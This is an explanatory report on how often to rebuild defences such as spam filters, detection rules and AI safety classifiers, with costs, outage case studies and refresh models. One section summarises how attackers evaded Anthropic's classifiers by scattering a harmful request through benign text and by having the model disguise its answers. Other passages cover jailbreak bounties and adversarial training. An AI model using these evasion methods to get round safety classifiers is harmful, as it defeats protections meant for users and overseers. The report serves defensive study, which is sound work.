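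Testing for false alarms requires a lot of harmless data. If a filter's false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n harmless messages is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when n = 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the provider has to run the filter on about 30,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms. A computer can run that test in minutes, but people have to examine whatever the filter flags. The provider should also test the new filter on old attacks, because it may catch the latest wording but miss attacks the old filter caught.

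Even a careful test can miss faults that appear only in real use, so many companies release a new version to a small group first, watch for trouble, and then widen the release. A fault that crashes every machine will show up in a group of ten, but one that crashes one machine in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a group of 1,000, so the owner needs a larger group or a longer wait. A better builder model might make fewer mistakes, but it can't speed up the collection of evidence from real use.

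The provider also keeps the old filter ready in case the new one fails. This costs little, but engineers need to check that they can still switch back if the new version breaks the machines or tools they would normally use to do it.

### Is generation now the cheap part?

Published figures suggest that reviewing an AI-written detection rule can cost more than generating it. ADÉ, Sublime's rule-writing system, averaged about $2.55 in model charges per rule, and AutoSigma cost less than a cent per threat report. Neither figure includes people's time. If we assume that a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each rule, the review costs $30, nearly twelve times ADÉ's model charge. At that wage, the review would cost less than the model only if it took less than about two and a half minutes.

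Cheap generation can make the whole cycle more expensive because it gives people more rules to check. At half an hour per rule, a reviewer would need more than ten hours to check the 21 rules that AutoSigma generated for an average report on cloud attacks. Automatic tests can reduce this work. In *Trident*, they removed more than a third of Gemini's rules.

Discovering an evasion can cost far more than either step. Vercel paid $50,000 for each distinct way past its React2Shell rules, nearly 20,000 times ADÉ's average charge per rule. This is an extreme case because Vercel needed results quickly in an emergency. For a provider that relies on complaints, the main drawback is delay.

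The claim is harder to test for large classifiers, because developers have to train them as well as generate the examples. Cunningham and colleagues give detailed running costs for Anthropic's later classifiers but no training costs. For verified code, generation includes the slow work of writing the proof, so a better builder model could cut a much larger share of the cycle than it could for classifiers.

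### How Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers

Anthropic announced its first Constitutional Classifiers on 3 February 2025 and published Constitutional Classifiers++ about eleven months later, in January 2026. It paid people to attack the system to find weaknesses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in the first week, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later programme that offered up to $25,000 for attacks on an updated version before its release.

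Cunningham and colleagues identified two broad weaknesses. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the classifier that read the question by splitting it into pieces and scattering them through harmless-looking material. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, and the classifier that read the answer couldn't recognise the disguise without seeing the question.

The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. The existing question classifier worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. But the change increased computation by half, and much of the remaining work went into reducing it. They next tried a small classifier that screened everything and passed suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It multiplies readings of Claude's internal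 activity by fixed weights and adds them up. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

The probe needs little extra computation because Claude has already done most of what is required. For example, the researchers calculated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

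The table compares the versions. A serious weakness is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
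| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals of harmless requests from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction in computation is large against either of the paper's baselines, but the fall in refusals is less clear. The 0.38% comes from the version tested in early 2025, while the earlier design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that design, refusals fell by about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it.

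Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, about ten months of full-time work for one person, and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four. If the final version were no better, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Paid testing can also miss weaknesses. Experts outside the programme found a universal jailbreak, one method that unlocks nearly every forbidden question, in the version with two ordinary classifiers, but nobody in the programme did.

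Eleven months is therefore a poor estimate of Anthropic's response time. The company was trying to cut costs as well as stop attacks, and the paper's refusal rates come partly from the first week after deployment, which suggests that intermediate versions were deployed earlier. One step with clear dates is the final version's shadow deployment, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real conversations without blocking them. A faster builder model would not have shortened this step.

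The new design's probe depends on the internal activity of a particular model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic would probably have to train another probe for each new model, even if no attacker had got past the old one. Training a probe is quick, but the company would still have to test the new probe.

Those tests also have to cover the software around the classifier. During the original paid test in Sharma and colleagues' study, one attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Better training of the classifier would not have fixed that error.

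### Three releases that went wrong

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers. The company released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules that it could update much faster, without the same staged release. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers.

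CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that a new rule compared 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Earlier rules had accepted any value in that position, so four previous releases had worked and the tests had passed. The checking program also expected 21 values and approved the file. Like the faulty parser in the payments example, Falcon didn't check a length before reading.

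According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But this didn't repair computers that had already crashed, many of which were stuck restarting. Staff at first had to repair machines by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the failure disrupted hospitals and airlines, and that Microsoft estimated about 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

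Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, updated its defender far more often. The company uses a classifier to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. According to its report on its outage of 18 November 2025, a database query rebuilt the classifier's list of features every five minutes so that the company could respond quickly to new bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage began after engineers changed the database's access permissions, which caused the query to return duplicate entries. The list grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200, and the software failed.

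An automated test detected the problem within minutes, but engineers took almost three hours to stop distributing the bad files. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked traffic by bot score would have turned away many real visitors.

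A rebuild every five minutes produces about 105,000 files a year. Even if only one in 100,000 had a serious fault, Cloudflare could expect about one such fault a year. Frequent releases therefore need very reliable automatic checks, since no person can review each one.

Cloudflare's next major outage came during its work on React2Shell. It had deployed an emergency firewall rule on 2 December. Three days later, engineers were increasing the amount of each request the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released that change gradually, but when an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they switched the tool off using a system that reached every server within seconds.

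Cloudflare (2025) reported that the command caused this outage by triggering a bug that had been in the older software for years. The engineers had followed the standard procedure. The company had often used the same emergency switch to disable faulty rules quickly, but never on a rule of this type.

| Incident | Until the main fault was fixed or withdrawn | Until service recovered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
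| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of Windows sensors online after ten days | About 8.5 million devices |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About three hours | Nearly six hours | Most of its core traffic |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | Customers with about 28% of its HTTP traffic |

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, says the November failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, less than the timeline in the company's first report implies.

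In all three cases, the company could send a change to a huge number of machines almost at once, which turned a small mistake into a large outage. An owner who uses a builder model to release rules more often would face the same danger, however good the rules were. None of these accounts attributes an outage to rules written by a general AI model, and only the December outage happened during an emergency.

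### Why safeguards slow the response

CrowdStrike added the missing length check, expanded its tests and began releasing rule files to successively larger groups. It now waits between groups to collect data, and customers can choose when they receive updates. Cloudflare built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network and automatically reverses harmful changes. After finishing the work, Cloudflare (2026) wrote that most internal configuration changes no longer reach its network instantly.

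These waits add to S and therefore to R. Suppose an email provider sends a new filter to 1% of its customers, then 10%, then 50%, and waits four hours at each stage before sending it to everyone. The spammer can still reach the customers who don't have it. The exposure is:

4 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.50 ≈ 9.6 hours

The provider therefore lets through about as much of the new spam as it would if it delayed the filter for everyone by 9.6 hours. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents:

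q × K > h × W

Here q is the chance that a release contains a disastrous fault, K is the damage staging would prevent if it did, h is the hourly damage from the evasion, and W is the exposure in hours. If one release in 1,000 would cause $50 million of preventable damage, staging saves an average of $50,000 per release. Staging is then worth 9.6 hours of exposure if the evasion costs less than about $5,200 an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same company might reasonably stage a routine update and rush an emergency one.

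Staging doesn't necessarily limit how often a company can release. In one week of April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs, often before the previous one had finished. But Vercel's firewall rules lasted an average of 2.4 hours during the first two days of its challenge. If staging had added twelve hours of waiting, attackers could have found ways past several updates before those updates reached most customers.

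Attackers may also benefit from seeing the new version early. Cloudflare's staged software releases reach free customers before paying ones. If anyone can open a free account, an attacker can start testing an update while most paying customers are still waiting for it. A similar gap arises when customers control when they install updates, because a company that delays them has a longer R than the security firm reports.

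If Cloudflare's software can't read a new bot-detection file, it now keeps using the old one. If no old file is available, it lets traffic through without that protection. These fallbacks keep websites online, but any evasion the new file would have stopped continues to work.

Adding safeguards can cause an outage. Cloudflare (2026) traced its 20 February 2026 outage to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses from one of its services. The company had made the change to replace a risky manual process.

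Some protection takes very little time. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed a computer the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain common type of notification, so a short trial on a small group of computers would probably have revealed the fault. An owner could require a ten-minute trial even in an emergency and save the longer waits for routine releases. The short trial would catch crashes but would probably miss a rule that wrongly blocks one customer in 10,000.

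## How often should the defender be regenerated?

An email provider that rebuilds its spam filter every day pays for many rebuilds it hardly needs, but rebuilding only once a year lets through a lot of avoidable spam. The best interval between rebuilds, T, depends on what each rebuild costs and how quickly losses grow without one. Three simple models with invented numbers show how. Drift and attackers call for different schedules because drift usually weakens a filter gradually, while an attacker who finds a way through can make it useless against a whole campaign at once.

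### A schedule for drift

Suppose a refresh costs C dollars, takes no time and restores the filter completely. Losses from drift start at zero after each refresh and grow by a dollars a day each day, so after t days the provider is losing a × t dollars a day. The model assumes that C and a never change and that nobody reacts to the filter. Over T days the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one refresh and dividing by T gives:

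Average daily cost = C/T + aT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2C/a)

With C = $2,000 and a = $40, the best interval is 10 days. The provider then spends $200 a day on refreshes and loses $200 a day to drift, for a total of $400.

The provider doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. Refreshing every 5 or 20 days instead of every 10 would cost $500 a day, only a quarter more than the $400 minimum. If a cheaper builder model reduced C, the best interval would shrink proportionally less, because it depends on the square root of C. If C fell by three-quarters, to $500, the best interval would halve to 5 days and the daily cost would halve to $200.

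The weakest assumption is that losses grow steadily. *Trident*'s frozen classifier, for example, held up for eight months and then got worse quickly. A more general rule, which works whenever losses don't fall over time, is to refresh when the current day's loss reaches the average daily cost of the cycle so far, including one refresh. In the example above, both are $400 on the tenth day. If the filter instead loses nothing for 240 days, after which losses grow by $40 a day each day, the best time to refresh is about five hours after the losses begin, at an average cost of about $8 a day. A ten-day schedule would cost $200 a day. To refresh at the best time, though, the provider would have to notice that the losses had begun.

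Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, asked when a predictive model is worth updating. They treated each update as an investment and calculated its return by dividing the reduction in error by the resources used. To measure the reduction, they kept the old model running beside the new one. They tested this on eight months of data from a chemical reactor, where the model predicted how active a catalyst was. Updating after every observation gave the best accuracy, but updating every 54 observations gave the best return on the computation used. When they updated every 110 observations and tracked the return over time, they found two periods in which updates achieved little, so an owner could have updated less often.

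An email provider could copy this method by letting the old filter score new mail without acting on it. But the policy with the highest return isn't always the cheapest overall. A $10 update that prevents $100 of losses has a higher return than a $1,000 update that prevents $3,000, but the first saves $90 after costs and the second saves $2,000. Žliobaitė and colleagues also studied a catalyst, which doesn't try to avoid the model's predictions as an attacker would, and they assumed that correct labels were free. In security, people often have to supply the labels, so the true cost of an update is higher and the best interval longer.

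### Refreshing when drift appears

An owner can monitor the data and refresh the defender when an alarm signals drift, rather than on a schedule. This works well if the alarm is reliable. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) criticises earlier methods for ignoring the cost of retraining, so false alarms trigger unnecessary retraining.

Two studies of Android malware compared retraining when an alarm is triggered with retraining on a regular schedule. Using the alarm, Mishra and Stamp trained 256 classifiers instead of 423, a reduction of 39%. The reduction ranged from 31% to 49% depending on the malware family, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

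*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work to three kinds of alarm. The researchers sorted 23,190 malicious apps from five families by date within each family, then divided each family into batches of 50. Classifiers had to tell apps in one family from apps in another. The researchers compared keeping the classifier from the first batch, retraining it on every batch, and retraining it only after an alarm.

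The alarm they judged best draws a boundary around the typical apps in a batch and goes off when the ratio of apps outside it to apps inside it changes by more than a set amount. A second alarm groups similar apps into clusters and measures how clearly the clusters separate. The third is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The table gives the results for a small neural network, averaged over all pairs of families.

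| Policy | Accuracy | Retraining avoided, compared with every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | All |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Boundary alarm | 94.9% | Over 65% |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| Statistical test | 93.8% | Over 69% |

Whether the boundary alarm is worth using depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an owner would otherwise refresh a defender 100 times at $2,000 each. The alarm avoids 65 of those refreshes, which saves $130,000. If the defender handles 100,000 cases in that time, the drop of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy causes about 1,800 extra mistakes. The alarm saves money if the average mistake costs less than about $72, which may be true of spam but probably not of ransomware.

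The experiment was also easier than real use. It included no harmless apps, so it doesn't show how often a malware detector would raise false alarms. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the same apps they used for testing, and call the resulting accuracy an upper bound. They also chose the alarm settings after seeing which gave the best results. Under the every-batch policy, each classifier learned from 30 apps in a batch and was tested on the other 20, as if correct labels arrived immediately. Real labels arrive late, which would hurt any policy that relies on retraining.

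### Why a drift alarm can miss a careful attacker

Both studies used alarms that monitor the data instead of the classifier's mistakes. Berruz Chungata and colleagues explain that counting mistakes is more reliable but requires correct labels, which owners of malware detectors generally lack. Monitoring the data can show that it has changed, but not whether anyone is evading the defender.

If a spammer rewrites an advertisement to look like an ordinary newsletter, the number of unusual messages may fall. A small campaign is also hard to detect. If 20 messages out of 10,000 are a new kind of spam, the change is probably smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation.

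The attacker can also avoid detection by changing slowly, because the clustering alarm and the statistical test both compare recent batches with one another. Suppose an alarm goes off when the share of unusual messages changes by more than five percentage points between batches. A spammer who adds four points each time can raise the share from 10% to 50% in ten batches without setting it off. Comparing each batch with a much older one would reveal the change but would also produce more false alarms from seasonal mail.

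Counting mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, because the provider's records treat unreported spam as harmless mail that the filter correctly delivered.

Attackers may even want to set off an alarm. If a few thousand strange but harmless messages can trigger a $2,000 refresh, a spammer can waste the provider's money while spending very little. Those messages may also end up in the training data for the next filter.

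Random checks are harder to avoid. If 1% of delivered mail is a new kind of spam, a random sample of 300 messages has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. At 20 seconds per message, one person can check the sample in 100 minutes. If the spam makes up 0.1% of delivered mail, that person would have to check 3,000 messages for the same chance of finding an example, which would take nearly 17 hours.

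### A schedule against an attacker

The drift formula doesn't work for a spammer who adapts, because the losses no longer grow gradually. In the second model, which leaves out drift, the attacker needs exactly E days to get past each new release, and causes no loss before then and L dollars of loss a day afterwards. Each release completely stops the old evasion, so the attacker has to start again. The provider refreshes on a fixed schedule and never responds early.

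If T is at least E, the attacker gets through for T − E days in each interval. The average daily cost is therefore:

(C + L(T − E))/T = L + (C − LE)/T

Each refresh keeps the attacker out for E days and so prevents LE dollars of loss. If C is less than LE, shortening the interval T saves money until T reaches E, after which extra refreshes prevent no further loss. The cheapest schedule is therefore to refresh every E days, at a cost of C/E a day. If C is more than LE, each refresh costs more than it saves, and the provider does better to accept the loss of L a day.

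The table uses C = $2,000 and L = $5,000.

| Refresh interval | Daily cost if E = 2 days | Daily cost if E = 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 days | $1,000 | $5,375 |
| 10 days | $4,200 | $5,075 |
| Never | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Against the slower attacker, refreshing every two days cuts the cost by 80%. The ten-day schedule that was ideal for drift costs more than four times as much as the two-day one. Against the faster attacker, refreshing is worthwhile only if C is below $1,250. Even at C = $1,000, refreshing every six hours would cost $4,000 a day and save only a fifth.

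A provider that stops trying to keep up with the faster attacker would still need to refresh the filter for drift. If the losses from the attacker and from drift add together, the average daily cost is L + (C − LE)/T + aT/2. Each refresh costs $2,000 but saves $1,250 by interrupting the attacker, so its net cost is $750 and the best interval falls from 10 days to about 6. The old filter is still worth running between refreshes because it blocks every spammer who hasn't learned to evade it.

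The assumption that E is always the same makes the schedule look better than it is. Suppose that an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of success in every hour, and that E averages m days. The average daily cost becomes:

L + (C − Lm(1 − e^(−T/m)))/T

With m = 2 days and the other numbers unchanged, the best interval is about 40 hours and the cost is about $2,800 a day. That is still less than the cost of never refreshing, but nearly three times the cost when E was exactly two days. The cost is higher because the attacker sometimes succeeds almost at once and has the rest of the interval to exploit it, while at other times the provider replaces a filter that nobody has evaded.

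### Should the schedule be predictable?

Attackers can also time their attacks around a fixed schedule. A spammer who discovers a new trick two days before a release might wait until after the release to use it, so that the engineers don't see any examples in time for the new filter.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this kind of timing as a game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any moment at a fixed cost, and each finds out what the other has done only by moving. A player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average cost of moving per unit of time.

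They first considered players who move at regular intervals from a random starting point. If a move costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth, and costs the attacker one and a half times as much, the defender moves every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5 days in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing pace alone. The attacker then has control for a third of the time on average, but scores zero because its moves cost as much as that control is worth. In this game's equilibrium, the player with the more expensive moves always scores zero.

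A defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up. An attacker who doesn't know when the defender will move has control for at most half the time between moves, on average. If an attack costs as much as three days of control is worth, attacking is not worthwhile when the defender moves more often than every six days. An attacker who can strike immediately after each move would have control for nearly all the time between moves, so the defender would have to move more often than every three days.

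The second model left out this possibility, because its attacker never gives up. Suppose the attacker who needs six hours also spends as much on each evasion as three days of successful spam would earn. Refreshing every three days would then make the attack unprofitable, and would cost the provider about $670 a day instead of $5,000. But if an evasion costs only an hour's earnings, the provider would have to refresh more than once every seven hours, which would cost over $6,800 a day. So the attacker's spending matters as well as its speed. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330 to run once its developers had built it, which suggests that deterrence by frequent refreshing will often be expensive.

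Regular intervals work badly against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that random intervals can make this knowledge useless. If the defender is equally likely to move at every moment, the attacker does best by moving at regular intervals, just as an attacker without the information would. In their experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time plus a random time after each move. But against an attacker who gets no information, regular intervals with a random start beat other random patterns with the same average rate.

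Spammers can tell that a new filter is in service when their messages stop arriving. However, a predictable schedule does less harm here than in *FlipIt*, where a move succeeds at once, because a spammer who starts work immediately after a release still needs time to find an evasion. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a game in which the attacker can see everything the defender does and both have limited resources. In that game, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random times without using feedback are best responses to each other.

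Random timing also raises costs. If the defender is equally likely to be regenerated at any moment, the daily cost in the drift model is C/m + am, where m is now the average interval. The lowest possible cost rises from $400 to about $566 a day, because the occasional long interval does a lot of damage. A provider could limit the increase by releasing on a random day within a narrow window.

*FlipIt* is a theoretical model that leaves out much of what matters for a spam filter. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game but keeps *FlipIt*'s assumption that nobody can control only part of the resource, whereas a spam filter that one spammer evades still stops others. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose when to move. This could suit an owner who doesn't know the attacker's habits, but it needs feedback that a frozen filter may not provide.

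Van Dijk and colleagues found that a player who lowers the cost of moving does better however the opponent plays, and they advised defenders to design systems that can be refreshed at low cost. That finding probably does carry over to defences built by AI.

### Responding after each evasion

A provider can avoid the problem of choosing T by releasing a new filter only when it discovers an evasion. The third model assumes that the attacker takes E to get past each release and the provider then takes R to notice and install a replacement. Both times stay the same in every round. Each round lasts E + R, and the attacker gets through for the last part of it:

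Exposed share of time = R/(E + R)

With R = 24 hours and E = 48 hours, the provider is exposed 33% of the time. If the attacker cuts E to 6 hours and R stays at 24 hours, exposure rises to 80%. To bring it back to 33%, the provider would have to cut R to 3 hours. In general, R has to fall by the same proportion as E to keep exposure constant.

A three-hour response would be difficult for any provider that releases its filters in stages. It would also be expensive. Using the same C and L as before, and measuring E and R in days, the average daily cost is:

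L + (C − LE)/(E + R)

This is the formula for a fixed schedule, with E + R in place of T. When E is 48 hours and R is 24 hours, the cost is about $2,330 a day. When E is 6 hours, a 24-hour response costs $5,600 a day and a 3-hour response costs $7,000. The faster response reduces exposure, but it requires nearly three releases a day, and each release costs more than the loss it prevents. The faster response saves money only if releases are cheap enough. At $500 per release, it would cost $3,000 a day, compared with $4,400 for the 24-hour response.

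### Intervals in working systems

Cloudflare rebuilt its bot classifier's feature list every five minutes. If a rebuild cost one cent, that interval would be optimal under the drift formula when the daily loss grows by about $1,660 each day. At that rate, after an hour without an update, the company would be losing only about $70 a day, so drift doesn't have to be extreme to justify the interval.

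But the calculation leaves out the risk of a bad release, like the one that caused the outage of November 2025. If one file in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage, each file has an expected cost of $100, and the best interval rises from five minutes to more than eight hours. These numbers are invented, and the real risk may depend more on changes to the surrounding software than on the number of files.

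Vercel's React2Shell rules lasted an average of 2.4 hours during the first two days of the challenge. If each version was evaded once and replaced 30 minutes later, the average time before evasion (E) was about 1.9 hours, and anyone who knew the latest bypass could have got through for about 21% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for Vercel's initial response time of two hours. Both percentages are rough because many researchers were working at once.

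If every version lasted only 1.9 hours before someone evaded it, the second model implies that Vercel's $50,000 payments were worthwhile only if an open bypass would have caused more than about $630,000 of damage a day. That threshold is probably too high, because the model assumes that the attacker can always find another bypass in the same time. New bypasses actually became rarer as Vercel's engineers closed the old ones, so each payment bought some lasting protection as well as a few hours of safety.

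## Can a frozen defender be built to last longer?

A small increase in evasion time, E, can decide whether refreshing pays. In the earlier example, a spammer who cost the provider $5,000 a day needed six hours to beat each $2,000 release, so the provider lost less money by not refreshing. If the spammer needed twelve hours, refreshing twice a day would cost $4,000 and prevent $5,000 of loss. An owner can try to gain those hours by covering variants of an attack in advance, training the defender against an attacker before release, limiting what attackers learn from each try, or giving different customers different versions.

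### Writing rules for variants in advance

A detection rule usually describes one way to carry out a step of an attack, and attackers often know others. A rule that looks for password theft through PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, will miss an attacker who steals passwords with another tool. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARMS that takes one existing Sigma rule and writes new rules for the techniques attackers are likely to use instead.

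ARMS finds substitutes in public catalogues of attack techniques, using three kinds of closeness. Structural closeness means that the catalogue lists two techniques under the same heading, as it does for PowerShell and the Windows command prompt. Functional closeness means that their descriptions have similar meanings. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, a or b, and ARMS keeps the pair if:

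(a · b) / (|a| |b|) > 0.75

Identical descriptions would score 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 produced 25 more rules but didn't increase the number of valid ones. Environmental closeness means two techniques need the same conditions, such as the same privileges, and serve the same broad goal. The match can be loose. In the paper's example, ARMS starts from a technique for listing a computer's user accounts and accepts one for listing its running programs. Both help an attacker explore the computer, but a list of programs won't supply the account names.

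ARMS then drops techniques that don't apply to the owner's systems, such as attacks on Macs at a company that uses only Windows. For each one left, it looks up two commands in a public library of scripted attacks, one for the original technique and one for the substitute. A language model compares them and writes a new rule. From 50 public rules, ARMS produced between 168 and 179 new ones, depending on the language model.

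According to the paper's summary, about 92% of the new rules "detect the original behavior despite attackers' technique variations". But this figure matches the share of rules that a security practitioner and a language model judged to be valid variants, which ranged from 88.8% to 95.9% across the three models. They were judging the content of the rules, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the rules caught.

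The researchers separately ran an attack simulator on a Windows 10 machine, where between 49 and 55 of the rules applied, and at least 94.1% of those raised an alert. This is better evidence that the rules work, but the simulated attacks used known techniques, and the evaluation gives no false positive rate. The researchers also didn't measure how quickly an attacker who had seen the rules would respond.

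ARMS also does not cover new tools and techniques that nobody has catalogued. Even catalogued techniques need a scripted example, and the library has examples for a little over 300 of the 636 techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue. An attacker can read the same public sources and pick something outside them. ARMS is therefore most likely to delay attackers who would otherwise switch to a familiar alternative. *Trident*'s rules about behaviour lasted a year under drift partly because malware has a limited number of ways to do its job. Covering more of those ways in advance extends that advantage.

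The extra rules need checking, however. At half an hour each, a reviewer would need 84 hours to check 168 rules, which would cost about $5,000 at the wage assumed earlier. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues suggest having people inspect only the doubtful rules, which would cost less but would rely on ARMS to identify which rules are doubtful.

### Training against an attacker before release

Instead of predicting variants from a catalogue, an owner can have a program search for evasions and train the defender on whatever it finds. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, describe this as a two-level optimisation:

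Defender: choose θ to minimise the average error on x + δ*(θ)

Attacker: choose δ*(θ) to make x most likely to pass as harmless

Here x is a program, θ stands for the classifier's settings, and δ*(θ) is the attacker's best change to a malicious program once those settings are fixed. The defender has to choose settings that will still work after the attacker responds.

The researchers approximated the solution by alternating between attack and training. They trained a classifier, used an automated tool called MAB-malware to disguise malicious programs until they got past it, added the disguised programs to the training data labelled as malicious, and trained again. MAB-malware makes changes that should leave a program working, such as adding harmless data or renaming its sections. They repeated this until the tool found almost no new ways past the classifier, which took three to five rounds.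 The table shows how often MAB-malware got past the classifier, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

| Malware family | No training against attacks | One round | Three to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% (16) | 6.25% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31) | 45.28% (80) | 1.89% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.00% (16) | 90.00% (60) | 0% |

The paper's summary compares evasion "as high as 90%" with a final rate of 0–1.89%. The 90% came from DCRat after one round of retraining, so a single round can be nearly useless. For DCRat, the tool disguised a full batch of 155 programs in each of three successive rounds before its success dropped sharply. An owner who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that the method didn't work.

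The final results rest on very few files. Judging by the percentages, each test used about 50 malicious programs, so 1.89% is probably one program out of 53, and 3,118 is probably the number of queries that one evasion took. When none of 50 programs gets through, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. The classifiers were also small, each trained on one family, and the researchers used MAB-malware for both training and testing. They showed that a defender can exhaust one tool's list of tricks, but a malware author can use tricks that aren't on the list.

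Go programs have faced a longer test. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, but earlier researchers trained an adversary solely to beat it, and that program won 97% of its games against KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger. The same strategy loses to human amateurs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness with nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also tested KataGo's official versions, whose developer had been adding examples of the attack to the training data since December 2022. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and about 64 are enough for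 superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| After nine rounds | Final one from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Official, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

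After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time, but not the latest one. The new adversary had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, but it still found another way to exploit rings of stones.

The nine rounds of extra training gave KataGo some protection. When it searched 4,096 positions, the new adversary won only 4% of games, and training the adversary further didn't help. But when KataGo searched 256 positions, the adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 processor-days of training, or five days on 100 processors. That was sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat KataGo without the extra training. The extra training therefore lengthened E only when KataGo also used more computation on each move. A spam filter that has to answer at once may not have time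 for more computation.

KataGo's official versions followed the same course. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that beat the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The developer added examples of that attack in February 2024, and by May another retrained adversary won 56% of games at the same level of search.

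The Go and malware results differ mainly in how many options the attacker had. MAB-malware has a short list of changes, so a few rounds can cover it. A ring of stones can take countless shapes, and KataGo learned to recognise particular ones but not the general danger, which a human beginner can understand after one explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that discovering attacks during the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A way to generate varied attacks with less computation might therefore produce a much better defender.

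*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) later tried this with a language model, training it alongside an attacker and then testing it with other automated attacks. The success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for an attack that writes readable prompts, but only from 61.6% to 25.3% for one that isn't limited to readable text. The protection carried over best to attacks that resembled those used in training.

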